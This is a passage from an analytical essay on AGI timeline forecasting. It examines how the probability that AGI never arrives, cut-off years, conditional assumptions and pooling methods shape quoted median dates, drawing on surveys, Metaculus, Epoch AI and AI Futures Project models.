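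There is also a good argument against giving impossibility zero probability. Benjamin Kuipers made it in response to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey of AI researchers. He pointed out that David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved his theorem about the limits of formal systems. Kuipers didn't think Gödel's theorem blocks AI, but he thought some barrier nobody has imagined could. His remarks appear in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, on the website of PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI.

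In his central case, Davidson gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. A weight of 10% or somewhat less is easier to defend than 0% or 100%.

### Civilization might collapse first

Two of the Samotsvety forecasters assigned 10% to 20% to "never" because a catastrophe might come before AGI. A catastrophe belongs in that category only if it permanently prevents AGI rather than postponing it.

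Medical statisticians also distinguish events that prevent an outcome from events that only delay it. In a study of cancer relapse, a patient who dies in a car crash can no longer relapse, so statisticians call the crash a competing risk. A drug that holds the cancer back for two years only delays the relapse. Human extinction is a competing risk for AGI, while a war that destroys every chip factory only delays AGI if the survivors eventually rebuild, even if that takes them 1,000 years.

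The case for a high probability is that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases will remain dangerous for as long as AGI takes, and a small yearly risk adds up. The best reply is that few catastrophes would be permanent. People got from the first farms to computers in roughly 10,000 years, and survivors would start with books and scrap metal. Rebuilding might be harder than building was, because people have already burned the most accessible coal and oil, but even if it delayed AGI until the year 9000, that would count as late arrival rather than "never".

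A yearly risk also counts towards "never" only while AGI has not arrived. Suppose that AGI has a constant hazard of 4% a year and that a permanent catastrophe has one of 0.2%. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is

0.2/(4 + 0.2) = 4.8%.

Over the 73 years to the end of 2100, the same 0.2% annual risk adds up to a 14% chance of catastrophe. A forecaster who assigned that 14% to "never" would set its probability nearly three times as high as it should be, because in most futures with a catastrophe, AGI arrives first.

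### A ban might last

The respondents whose remarks PT-AI collected disagreed widely about whether people will choose to stop developing human-level AI. One hoped that people would give up the dream of it, as most had given up the dream of holidays on the moon. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, didn't see what would motivate anyone to build machines with broad freedom to act, although he could imagine machines with very broad knowledge that advised people. But an anonymous respondent wrote "There is no stopping this", and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, expected economic and military pressure to speed up development.

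A ban adds to the probability of "never" only if it lasts forever, which is much less likely than lasting a few decades. If there is a 1% chance each year that governments lift the ban or that someone evades it, the ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 0.7% chance of lasting five centuries. A ban can last forever only if that yearly chance shrinks towards zero quickly enough, for the same mathematical reason as with the falling hazard of AGI described earlier.

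Most of the probability that forecasters give to deliberate restraint, such as Ord's 10% or more by 2040, belongs under delay rather than "never". A government enforcing a ban on AGI would have to stay willing and able through every later change of leadership, while the knowledge needed to break the ban kept spreading. A higher figure for "never" could be defended if the chance of AGI being built shrank over time. That might happen if a world government that controlled chip production got better at monitoring, or if people who had lived well without AGI for 200 years lost interest in it.

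The next table combines the three sources, using invented figures. It gives impossibility 5%, a permanent catastrophe a hazard of 0.2% a year and a permanent ban a hazard of 0.3% a year. If i is the probability of impossibility and a, c and b are the hazards of AGI, catastrophe and ban, then

P(never) = i + (1 − i) × (c + b)/(a + c + b).

| Source of "never" | If AGI's hazard is 4% a year | If AGI's hazard is 1% a year |
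|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Permanent catastrophe comes first | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Permanent ban comes first | 6.3% | 19.0% |
| Total | 15.6% | 36.7% |

### People might never agree on what counts

Some respondents to the Müller and Bostrom survey expected problems with its milestone, a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One thought machines might already have met this standard, depending on whether "researcher" counts as one profession or hundreds. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer expected the professions to have changed completely by the time such a machine exists. Another respondent cited the computer scientist Peter Gacs's prediction that people will decide that whatever machines can do is unworthy of humans, so they will never have to concede defeat.

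These are good reasons to expect a long argument over whether AGI has arrived, but a government that heard "never" and made no preparations would be badly surprised if the machines arrived while people still disagreed about whether they were AGI. A permanent dispute therefore needs its own share of the probability, separate from "never". The same applies if researchers stop using the term "AGI", because a system could still meet the written criteria. The exception is a forecast of when people will agree that AGI has arrived. For example, the 20% that the 2026 panel left over covers continued disagreement as well as late arrival and no arrival.

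### What people have answered

*The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) describes AI@50, a three-day meeting held in July 2006 to celebrate the field's founding workshop of 1956 and discuss where AI was going. Participants voted on multiple-choice questions, and *Future progress in artificial intelligence* later published some of the counts.

| What the participants had to date | Votes for "never" | All votes | Share |
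|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 50 | 123 | 41% |
| We understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 19 | 89 | 21% |
| We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 15 | 110 | 14% |

On the question about every aspect of human intelligence, another 50 people chose "more than 50 years", and only 23 chose anything sooner. The much lower shares for understanding the brain suggest that many voters thought machines would one day simulate human thought but still lack some part of human intelligence. *AI@50 Survey*, a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, cites two cautions from Luke Muehlhauser, who had reviewed such predictions: many of the voters were probably college students, and some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

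The 41% is also a share of voters, not a probability. Someone who thought "never" slightly more likely than the other options would have cast the same vote as someone certain that machines would never do it.

Müller and Bostrom's survey is more informative because respondents gave a year between 2012 and 5000, or ticked "never", for each of three levels of confidence. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. Two (1.2%) ticked "never" for 10% confidence, seven (4.1%) for 50% and 28 (16.5%) for 90%.

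A tick for 90% means that there was no year by which the respondent would be 90% confident of arrival. Her probability of "never" was therefore above 10%, though she need not have been certain of it. If everyone answered all three questions consistently, the ticks divide the respondents into four groups.

| Answers | People | Implied probability of never |
|---|---|---|
| A year for all three | 142 | at most 10% |
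| "Never" for 90% only | 21 | between 10% and 50% |
| "Never" for 50% and 90% | 5 | between 50% and 90% |
| "Never" for all three | 2 | above 90% |

The average probability of "never" is about 4% using the lowest possible value in every group and about 18% using the highest. A few of these answers might mean "very late", because anyone who expected to reach 90% confidence only after the year 5000 couldn't enter that date.

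The published medians exclude the "never" ticks. For the 90% question, the reported median of 2075 covers only the 142 dated answers. If the 28 ticks count as later than every date, the median of all 170 answers falls about 60% of the way through the dated ones. PT-AI's published tables don't list individual answers, so they allow only a rough estimate of that year. Measured from 2012, the dated answers have a median wait of 63 years and a mean of 171. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with that median and mean has a standard deviation of 432 years, fairly close to the 396 in the tables. The curve reaches 60% in about 2103, so counting the ticks moves the 90% median later by roughly 28 years. The same method moves the 50% median only from 2040 to about 2042, because few people ticked "never" for that question.

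Secondary sources may omit that some respondents ticked "never". AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, for example, gives the medians without mentioning those answers. Some later surveys could not have shown doubt that AGI will ever arrive in their combined results. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the analysts fitted each person's answers to a gamma distribution, which gives "never" zero probability.

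The 2012–13 figures probably understate the total probability that AGI never arrives. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which excludes most collapses and arguably a ban. People who think the idea is misguided may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got three more responses. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are too few to rule it out.

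The questionnaire's wording also affected the answers. Nearly 18% of respondents, about 30 people, agreed that "no method will ever contribute" to reaching the milestone, yet only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which its probability would reach 50%. More than 20 people must therefore have given a year while apparently saying that no method would help. They may have meant that no single method would be enough. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complained that the questionnaire had no separate options for people who doubted that anyone would reach the goal and people who were convinced that nobody would.

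Mark Bishop, who also works on AI, said he felt forced to answer "never" because the definition required one machine to master most professions at once, though he could imagine machines matching people in narrow fields. The 2006 question demanded even more, asking about every aspect of human intelligence. This may explain much of the gap between the 41% who answered "never" then and the 4.1% who did so six years later when asked when the probability would reach 50%. A forecaster who uses a survey's probability of "never" therefore needs to use the survey's definition too.

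### Why data cannot soon separate "never" from "very late"

Doctors face a similar uncertainty about patients who have not relapsed. Some are cured, and others will relapse later. Statisticians describe such a group with a cure model:

S(t) = q + (1 − q) × S₀(t),

where S(t) is the share who have not relapsed by time t, q is the share who never will, and S₀(t) is the survival function of those who eventually do.

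Suppose 40% of the patients in a trial have not relapsed after ten years. All of them might be cured, so that q is 40%. Or q might be 10%, with the other 30% relapsing after the trial ends. If S₀ can have any shape, both values of q can produce exactly the same results for the first ten years. Statisticians say that q is not identifiable from ten years of data, however many patients the trial enrolls.

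They can deal with this problem in two ways. One is to assume a particular shape for S₀, but the estimate of q then depends on that assumption. The better way is to follow patients long after relapses have become rare. If hundreds of patients remain under observation and none relapses between the fifth year and the tenth, the curve has levelled off, and for many cancers a new wave of relapses in the twelfth year would be medically surprising.

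Neither method works well for AGI. Forecasters have only one history to observe, which is like having one patient who hasn't relapsed yet, so they can't see whether arrivals tail off across many civilizations. They can assume a shape for the curve, as the designers of forecasting models do, but that assumption then largely determines the probability that AGI never arrives.

Forecasters can update as the years pass. In the invented forecast, if AGI has not arrived by time t, the probability of never becomes 0.2/S(t), where S(t) is now the survival function for AGI.

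| No AGI by the end of | Arrives by 2150 | Arrives after 2150 | Never | New overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 72% | 8% | 20% | 2060 |
| 2035 | 65% | 10% | 25% | 2075 |
| 2045 | 53% | 13% | 33% | 2138 |
| 2075 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2500 |

The last median is 2500 because the invented forecast includes no arrival dates after that year. The chance of arrival reaches exactly 50% in 2500 and never goes higher.

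In every row, "never" is two and a half times as likely as arrival after 2150. In both cases AGI does not arrive by the end of 2150, so its absence until then is not evidence for one over the other. As years pass without AGI, probability moves from the earlier dates to these two possibilities in the same proportion.

The probability that AGI is impossible rises slowly, even after a long wait. Under Davidson's central assumptions, with calendar years as the trials, AGI has a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year if it is possible. The chance of getting through the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 without it is then 299/363, or 82%. If AGI is impossible, that chance is 100%. An initial 10% probability of impossibility therefore rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82), or about 12%. The increase is only two percentage points because a first-year chance of 1/300 already implies a long wait even if AGI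 is possible.

### What would change the figure

Waiting can't confirm that AGI will never arrive, but its arrival would reduce the probability of "never" to zero. Until then, a forecaster has to look for evidence about each source of that probability. Together, the survey answers and the arguments above are compatible with anything from a few percent to about 25%. A forecaster would need a reason to go above 50%, either considerable confidence that AGI is impossible or an expectation that it will take so long that something else will probably stop it first.

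A mathematical proof that no computer could do some essential part of human work would sharply raise the probability that AGI never arrives. Landgrebe and Smith also make a testable prediction that machines will fail tests built from constantly renewed material absent from their training. They concede that current models already show some measurable ability on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. The longer models keep improving on many kinds of new problems, the less likely it is that AGI is impossible.

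Flaws in existing tests are weaker evidence. Landgrebe and Smith cite OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, which found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined. Signs that models had seen some solutions in training suggest their scores were too high. But some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would have made the scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that a benchmark's failure does not show that AGI is impossible.

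Evidence about recovery matters as much as evidence about danger in estimating the chance that a collapse permanently prevents AGI. New weapons could raise the yearly risk of a disaster, while stores of seeds, tools and technical knowledge would make it more likely that the disaster only delays AGI. A forecaster would learn less about whether a ban would last from the signing of a treaty than from whether its inspections survived a change of government in the countries most able to break it.

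News of faster AI progress also lowers the probability of "never", because it means a catastrophe or a ban has less time to happen before AGI arrives. With the invented figures for the three sources, raising AGI's hazard from 1% to 4% a year cuts that probability from 37% to 16%.

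## How a cut-off year changes the headline date

Turning a forecast into a date can discard the forecaster's probability of "never", even if she chose it carefully. This happens most easily when a question, survey or simulation stops at a fixed year, called its horizon.

Suppose a programmer simulates the invented forecast 10,000 times and stops every run at the end of 2100. AGI arrives in 6,400 of the runs, and the other 3,600 have no date. If she deletes the undated runs, which is called truncation, the median of the remaining 6,400 dates is 2041. If she keeps them as one group labelled "later or never", which is called censoring, and ranks that group after every dated run, the median of all 10,000 runs is 2060.

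### Why truncation can only make the date earlier

Let H be the horizon and F(H) the probability that AGI arrives by then. Truncation rescales the cumulative curve so that it reaches 100% at H:

F_H(t) = F(t)/F(H), for t up to H.

Truncation never moves the median later. F(H) is at most 1, so dividing by it raises the curve or leaves it unchanged. Let m be the overall median. If m is no later than H, then F_H(m) ≥ F(m) ≥ 0.5, so the truncated curve has reached 50% by m. If m is later than H, or doesn't exist, the truncated median is H or earlier because no later dates remain.

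Censoring at a cut-off year H doesn't change F(t), the probability that AGI arrives by year t, for any year up to H. The median therefore stays the same if F(t) reaches 50% by H, and otherwise it is "after H".

The same formula shows how far truncation moves the date. The truncated median is the year when the original curve reaches half of F(H). In the invented forecast, F(2100) is 64%, so the truncated median is the year when the original curve reaches 32%. The next table applies this to three conditions.

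| Outcomes kept | Share of the forecast kept | Median | Overall chance of arrival by that year | 90% year | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including "never" | 100% | 2060 | 50% | none | infinite |
| Arrival at any date | 80% | 2045 | 40% | 2150 | 2082 |
| Arrival by the end of 2100 | 64% | 2041 | 32% | 2072 | 2046 |
| Arrival by the end of 2050 | 43% | 2036 | 22% | 2045 | 2036 |

All four rows come from the same beliefs. The year 2045 appears twice, once as the date by which AGI is 50% likely and once as the date by which it is 90% likely. Truncation moves the 90% year more than the median because it lowers the cumulative probability required for the 90% year by more. With a horizon of 2100, the required probability drops from 90% to 57.6% for the 90% year, from 50% to 32% for the median, and only from 10% to 6.4% for the 10% year. The 80% interval, which started in 2031 and had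 no upper limit, becomes 2030 to 2072, making the forecaster look much more certain than she is.

A truncated median doesn't show how likely AGI is. Two people who give AGI a 1% and a 99% chance of arriving by 2100 both have a truncated median of 2064 if they spread that chance evenly over the years from 2028.

Like the mean given arrival, a truncated median can become earlier when the forecaster becomes more pessimistic. If the invented forecaster decides that AGI will never come unless it comes by 2045, her probability of arrival by 2100 falls from 64% to 40%. She no longer has an overall median, but her truncated median moves from 2041 to 2035.

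### Five models cut off at 2100

Published forecasts show how much a cut-off year can change the headline date. Epoch AI reviewed five models and lists enough points for four of them to estimate the effect of dropping everything after 2100. It also lists a weighted average of all five. Entries marked "about" are linear interpolations between the published points.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival by 2100 | Overall median | Median after dropping everything beyond 2100 |
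|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-copying model | 88% | 2064 | about 2061 |
| Cotra's 2020 model | 78% | 2052 | about 2046 |
| Weighted average of five models | 54% | 2089 | 2050 |
| Davidson's model | 20% | after 2100 | 2044 |
| Insights model | 15% | after 3000 | about 2048 |

Davidson's model gives AGI only a 20% chance this century, yet after truncation it has the earliest date in the table. The brain-copying model, with the highest chance by 2100, has the latest. A reader who saw only the last column would think that the models roughly agreed and that Davidson's was the most optimistic. (The fifth model, based on economic growth, has no row of its own because its listed figures conflict: a 10% chance by 2042 but only 8% by 2050.)

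The brain-copying model's median barely moves because little of its probability lies after 2100 and its curve is steep around the median. The weighted average's median moves by 39 years because 46% of its probability lies after 2100 and its curve is shallow.

### Metaculus

Metaculus reports the chance of a date past its cut-off year separately from the median. In August 2025, its question on the first general AI system had a median of July 2032 and a 1.4% chance of a date after 2199, when the question closes. Judging by how the site resolved the SpaceX question, that 1.4% includes the chance that no such system is ever built.

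Metaculus does not state beside these figures whether the median counts that 1.4%, but it lists both as parts of one forecast, which suggests that it does. Excluding the 1.4% would lower the level that the curve must reach from 50% to 49.3%. The curve was rising by roughly three to five percentage points a year around the median, so the date would move only two or three months earlier.

The cut-off year used to matter more. For October 2022, Epoch AI lists a Metaculus median of 2039 and a 90th percentile of 2193, which puts close to 10% of the probability beyond the upper bound. Dropping that share would have moved the median to about 2037. This estimate is approximate because Epoch AI interpolated some of the values in its review.

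The next table tracks the general AI question since then. The last two rows come from Metaculus' list of questions, which omits the share after 2199.

| Source and date | 25% date | Median | 75% date | After 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 2.7% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 1.4% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | – |
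| Metaculus, October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | – |

Between December 2024 and August 2025, the median moved six months later, while the share of the forecast falling after 2199 halved. Forecasters had come to think AGI was slightly less likely in the next decade and also less likely to arrive very late or never, but the median shows only the first change.

Forecasters probably give little thought to the last percent or two. In July 2025, the forecast on Anthony's question about weakly general AI had 1.5% after 2200. A month later, the forecast for the harder milestone had slightly less than that after 2199, although the easier milestone's share should be no larger. Anthony's question also had 0.1% on dates before March 2020. Shares this small may reflect forgotten forecasts and careless settings as much as anyone's views on whether AGI is possible.

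The Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved from 23 June 2028 in June 2026 to 3 September 2027 by late October, when the 25% and 75% dates were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The 25% date had already passed, so more than a quarter of the probability was on past dates even though the question was still open. Some forecasters may not have updated their forecasts, and others may have thought that an existing system would turn out to qualify. A reader who is sure that no system had met the criteria by then should drop the past dates and rescale the remaining probability to 100%, which moves the median later, to about the end of 2028. Dropping the latest dates from a forecast moves the median earlier.

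The combined LessWrong forecast from 2020 had a median of June 2047, with about a fifth of the probability in a bin for "after 2100" and "never". If the users had excluded that bin, the headline date would have been the year when the original cumulative probability reached about 40%.

### A market that displays an average

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of Metaculus's general AI question with the same resolution criteria. In April 2026 the market displayed "2,036.38 expected", a date in May 2036. The expected date is a mean, so it depends on how the market limits late dates.

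The market's range appears to end in 2100. Two simple ways to get a finite average from such a range are to count any probability after 2100 as if it fell in 2100, or to leave it out. For the invented forecast, counting it as 2100 gives 2066, which is the restricted mean described earlier, and leaving it out gives 2046. The twenty-year gap comes entirely from how each method treats the 36% probability after 2100.

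Even if Manifold counts late outcomes as 2100, its figure of 2036 is compatible with quite different forecasts. If 2100 gets 5% of the probability, the rest must average 2033, and if it gets 10%, the rest must average 2029. Someone who compares 2036 with a median from Metaculus and concludes that Manifold's traders expect AGI later may be seeing only the difference between a mean and a median.

Markets on a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive before 2030, avoid this problem. They resolve as "no" whether AGI arrives later or never, so the price already accounts for both.

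### The AI 2027 simulation

A simulation can produce dates far beyond any question's range, and its programmer decides how to handle them. In *Timelines Forecast*, written for the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland's overall forecast in April 2025 had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to ">2050". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a median of 2033 and an interval from 2027 to ">2050".

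Lifland and FutureSearch both gave a 90% year of ">2050". A forecast that drops everything after 2050 can't produce that result, so they must have counted later dates and given them at least 10%. Jurkovic's interval ended in 2040, so he gave dates after 2050 at most 10%. Lifland's upper end was first published as 2050, and he corrected it to ">2050" four days later. The correction didn't change his median, but anyone who had copied the original would have reported the wrong 90% year for him.

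The late outcomes in this simulation are slow arrivals rather than failures to arrive. One of its two methods extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length was 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks that take people ten working years, about 16.3 doublings from the March 2025 level. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the later ones follow one of three patterns.

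| Later doublings | Lifland's probability | Time for 16.3 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 3.1 years | spring 2028 |
| All take the same time | 45% | 6.1 years | spring 2031 |
| Each takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 14.0 years | early 2039 |

These dates use only the central values and ignore the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up AI research. In the slowest pattern, a first doubling of nine months instead of 4.5 would push the date to 2053. Even then, the required task length is finite and the doublings never stop, so every run would eventually produce a date rather than "never". Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no major disruption to supplies, which excludes most of the ways AGI might fail to arrive.

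In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, and the upper ends of his intervals for the two methods became 2052 and 2095. These years are more useful than ">2050" because they show that one method's tail is much longer than the other's.

Keeping the late runs also made the median less sensitive to assumptions about distant years. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, a critic called the forecast's assumptions about growth in computing and algorithms after 2028 implausible. One of the forecast's authors replied that changing them wouldn't affect his most likely year or his median much, and agreed that the tail should be long. That is correct if he counts the late runs. If he deleted every run that passed 2050, slower growth after 2028 would cause more runs to be deleted, which could make his median earlier.

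### Later models and their conditions

The AI Futures Project's next model, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models had. The August 2026 version, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest form of the method, Kokotajlo puts the present uplift at 2, assumes that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects full automation when uplift reaches 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would eventually reach 20 at any positive growth rate, so this formula also gives "never" a probability of zero.

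The full model contains a less obvious choice of the same kind. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, the curve would approach full automation without reaching it, and people would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which the modellers considered unrealistic. They may well be right, but the height of the ceiling reflects a belief about whether full automation is possible, and few readers of the resulting date will know about it.

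Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident. It gave full coding automation a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. That raised the probability of "later or never" from a little over 10% to 20%.

For the next step, from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Halstead instead drew a maximum duration for each run, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit, and shortened any run that exceeded its maximum. A run in which progress would have stalled for a century after the automation of coding therefore has a three-in-four chance of reaching the next step within ten years of that automation. He made this adjustment because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would make long delays less likely. Still, it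 removes much of the tail by assumption, and anyone quoting his later percentiles should mention it.

The project's supplementary materials at first implied that its forecasters allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some were explicitly assuming that there would be none. The August update then ruled out slowdowns by assumption. This resembles truncation, except that it excludes a cause of delay instead of a range of dates. The excluded futures tend to be those in which AGI arrives late, so the headline date moves earlier.

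That condition became important in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as in previous years. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the project's response that all its forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

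Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo's own, shorter statement that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", which includes no condition or probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push it past the end of that year. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Accounting for a slowdown changes her forecast from "probably in 2027" to "probably not in 2027", even though her views about the technology are the same. Mother Jones objected instead that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders could not judge how convincing it was.

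### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model that estimates how much computation transformative AI would need and when developers could afford it. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran it with Epoch AI's default inputs and again with growth rates and spending estimates from participants in the 2022 tournament.

| Inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Later or never | Published median |
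|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults | 70% | 76% | 80% | 20% | 2036 |
| Tournament experts | 49% | 65% | 74% | 26% | 2052 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 38% | 53% | 66% | 34% | 2065 |

These figures show that the published medians count the leftover probability as late. With the superforecasters' inputs, a straight line from 38% in 2050 to 53% in 2070 reaches 50% in 2066, very close to the published 2065. If the model had dropped everything after 2100, the median would have been the year the curve reached 33%, which is before 2050. The experts' row is also consistent with this, since the line reaches 50% in 2052.

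The model draws random samples, so its results vary, and Hadshar averaged five runs for each set of inputs to account for this. Three of roughly 50 runs returned a median of ">2100", and she left them out after Epoch AI's team agreed that they were very likely a glitch. This was reasonable, because the other runs had medians many decades earlier. But ">2100" can't be averaged with ordinary years, and a researcher who routinely deleted such results would unintentionally truncate her forecast. The middle result of the five would have been a safer summary, because it is still a specific year if one or two runs return ">2100".

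### Checking a quoted date

A reader can check the last year that an AGI forecast's question or simulation covered, how much probability falls after that year, and whether the quoted date includes that probability. An upper percentile such as ">2050" is good evidence that it does, and so is a median that matches the published probabilities, as in the Direct Approach.

If a forecaster's median date leaves out outcomes after the cut-off year, but she has published the share of probability she kept, her chance of AGI arriving by that date is half that share. This is how the panel survey's 80% share and 2050 date became a 40% chance by 2050. If she hasn't published the share, the date can't be converted and shouldn't go in the same chart as overall medians.

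A cut by cause is harder to spot, because a forecast that assumes no war or slowdown may have no final year. A reader can detect both kinds of cut by asking the forecaster how likely it is, all things considered, that AGI will have arrived by the year they named. If that year is an overall median, the answer is 50%. The invented forecaster would have to answer 32% for 2041 and 22% for 2036.

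## Combining forecasters when some of them say "never"

Many published dates summarize a group's answers, and someone has to pool the individual forecasts into one. Suppose three people forecast AGI as follows.

| Forecaster | By 2040 | By 2100 | Ever | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 20% | 30% | 70% |

The simplest method is to average the probabilities for each date. That gives 40% by 2040, 67% by 2100 and 73% ever, which leaves 27% for "never". C's forecast accounts for 23 of those 27 percentage points. Averaging makes sense for a reader who has no idea whom to trust, because adopting one of the three forecasts at random would give the same overall probabilities.

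Taking the median probability for each date gives 40%, 80% and 90%, which is B's forecast. The pooled probability of never is now 10%, and it would still be 10% if C became certain that AGI is impossible. Interpolating linearly between the dates gives an overall median year of 2063 using averages and 2055 using medians.

The medians have to come from the cumulative probabilities, because medians taken separately for each period may not add up to 100%. Here they would be 40% for the years to 2040, 20% for 2041 to 2100, 10% for later dates and 10% for "never", a total of only 80%. Averages add up to 100% either way.

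### Averaging years, and leaving C out

Pooling years is harder. A's median is 2036 if her probability rises steadily from the end of 2027, B's is 2055, and C has none. The average of the three is infinite or undefined, depending on how the analyst records C's missing median. The median of the three is still 2055, because C's missing date can count as later than the others.

C's doubts about AGI are not a good reason to exclude her, though evidence that she misread the question could be. Without her, the average probabilities are 60% by 2040, 90% by 2100 and 95% ever. The probability of never falls from 27% to 5%, and the overall median moves from 2063 to 2038, although no individual forecast has changed. Müller and Bostrom did something similar when they left "never" answers out of their published medians.

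Asking everyone for a median date "if AGI ever arrives" would get an answer from C too, and the three dates would be 2036, 2048 and 2085. But giving C's date the same weight as A's ignores how unlikely C thinks AGI is to arrive at all. If the analyst applies the condition to each forecast and then averages the curves, the pooled median is 2052. If she averages the original curves first and then applies the condition, it is 2039. The second calculation weights forecasters by how likely they think AGI is to arrive, so A gets 45% of the weight and C only 14%. Both results could be labeled "median date if AGI arrives".

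### Multiplying odds

Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For n forecasters, the analyst multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.

The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than the average does. In an example from Adamczewski, one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.0%. That is an advantage if the second person has good reasons for being so sure, but a disadvantage if she is overconfident.

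The method fails for A, B and C. C's 0% by 2040 means odds of zero, so the product is zero and the pooled probability is 0%, despite A's 80%. A's 100% by 2100 means infinite odds, so the pooled probability by then is 100%, despite C's 20%. Together, these results would imply that AGI is certain to arrive between 2041 and 2100, which none of the three believes. If one forecaster gave 0% and another gave 100% for the same year, the pooled probability would be undefined.

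Adamczewski ran into this problem with the 2023 survey of AI researchers. For nearly every year, many of the individual curves were practically at 0% or 100%. One way around this is to winsorize the probabilities, which means replacing the most extreme ones with milder ones. The next table shows the result for the three forecasters.

| Lowest and highest probability allowed | By 2040 | By 2100 | Ever | Never |
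|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 12% | 91% | 94% | 6% |
| 1% and 99% | 23% | 82% | 88% | 12% |
| 10% and 90% | 40% | 68% | 77% | 23% |

The analyst's choice of limits moves the probability of never from 6% to 23%. The last row is close to the plain averages of 40%, 67% and 73%. Adamczewski found roughly the same match in the survey data. He considered limits of 10% and 90% too strict, since the survey asked people for the years when they would be 10% and 90% confident. He rejected winsorizing for headline results because the limits are so subjective.

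The choice of method matters much less when nobody is certain. Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave AGI a 67% to 93% chance of arriving by 2100. The average of their forecasts is 81%, the median is 80%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 82%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known pooled forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they emailed 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, and 1,607 of the messages failed. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

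Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), looked for signs that people with unusual opinions had been more likely to respond, and found none that would change the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the survey, but it also means many of the dates are probably quick guesses.

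Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility rather than adoption, so slow deployment by employers should not affect either date. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks (1,714 responses) and by 2116 for occupations (774 responses), even though an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

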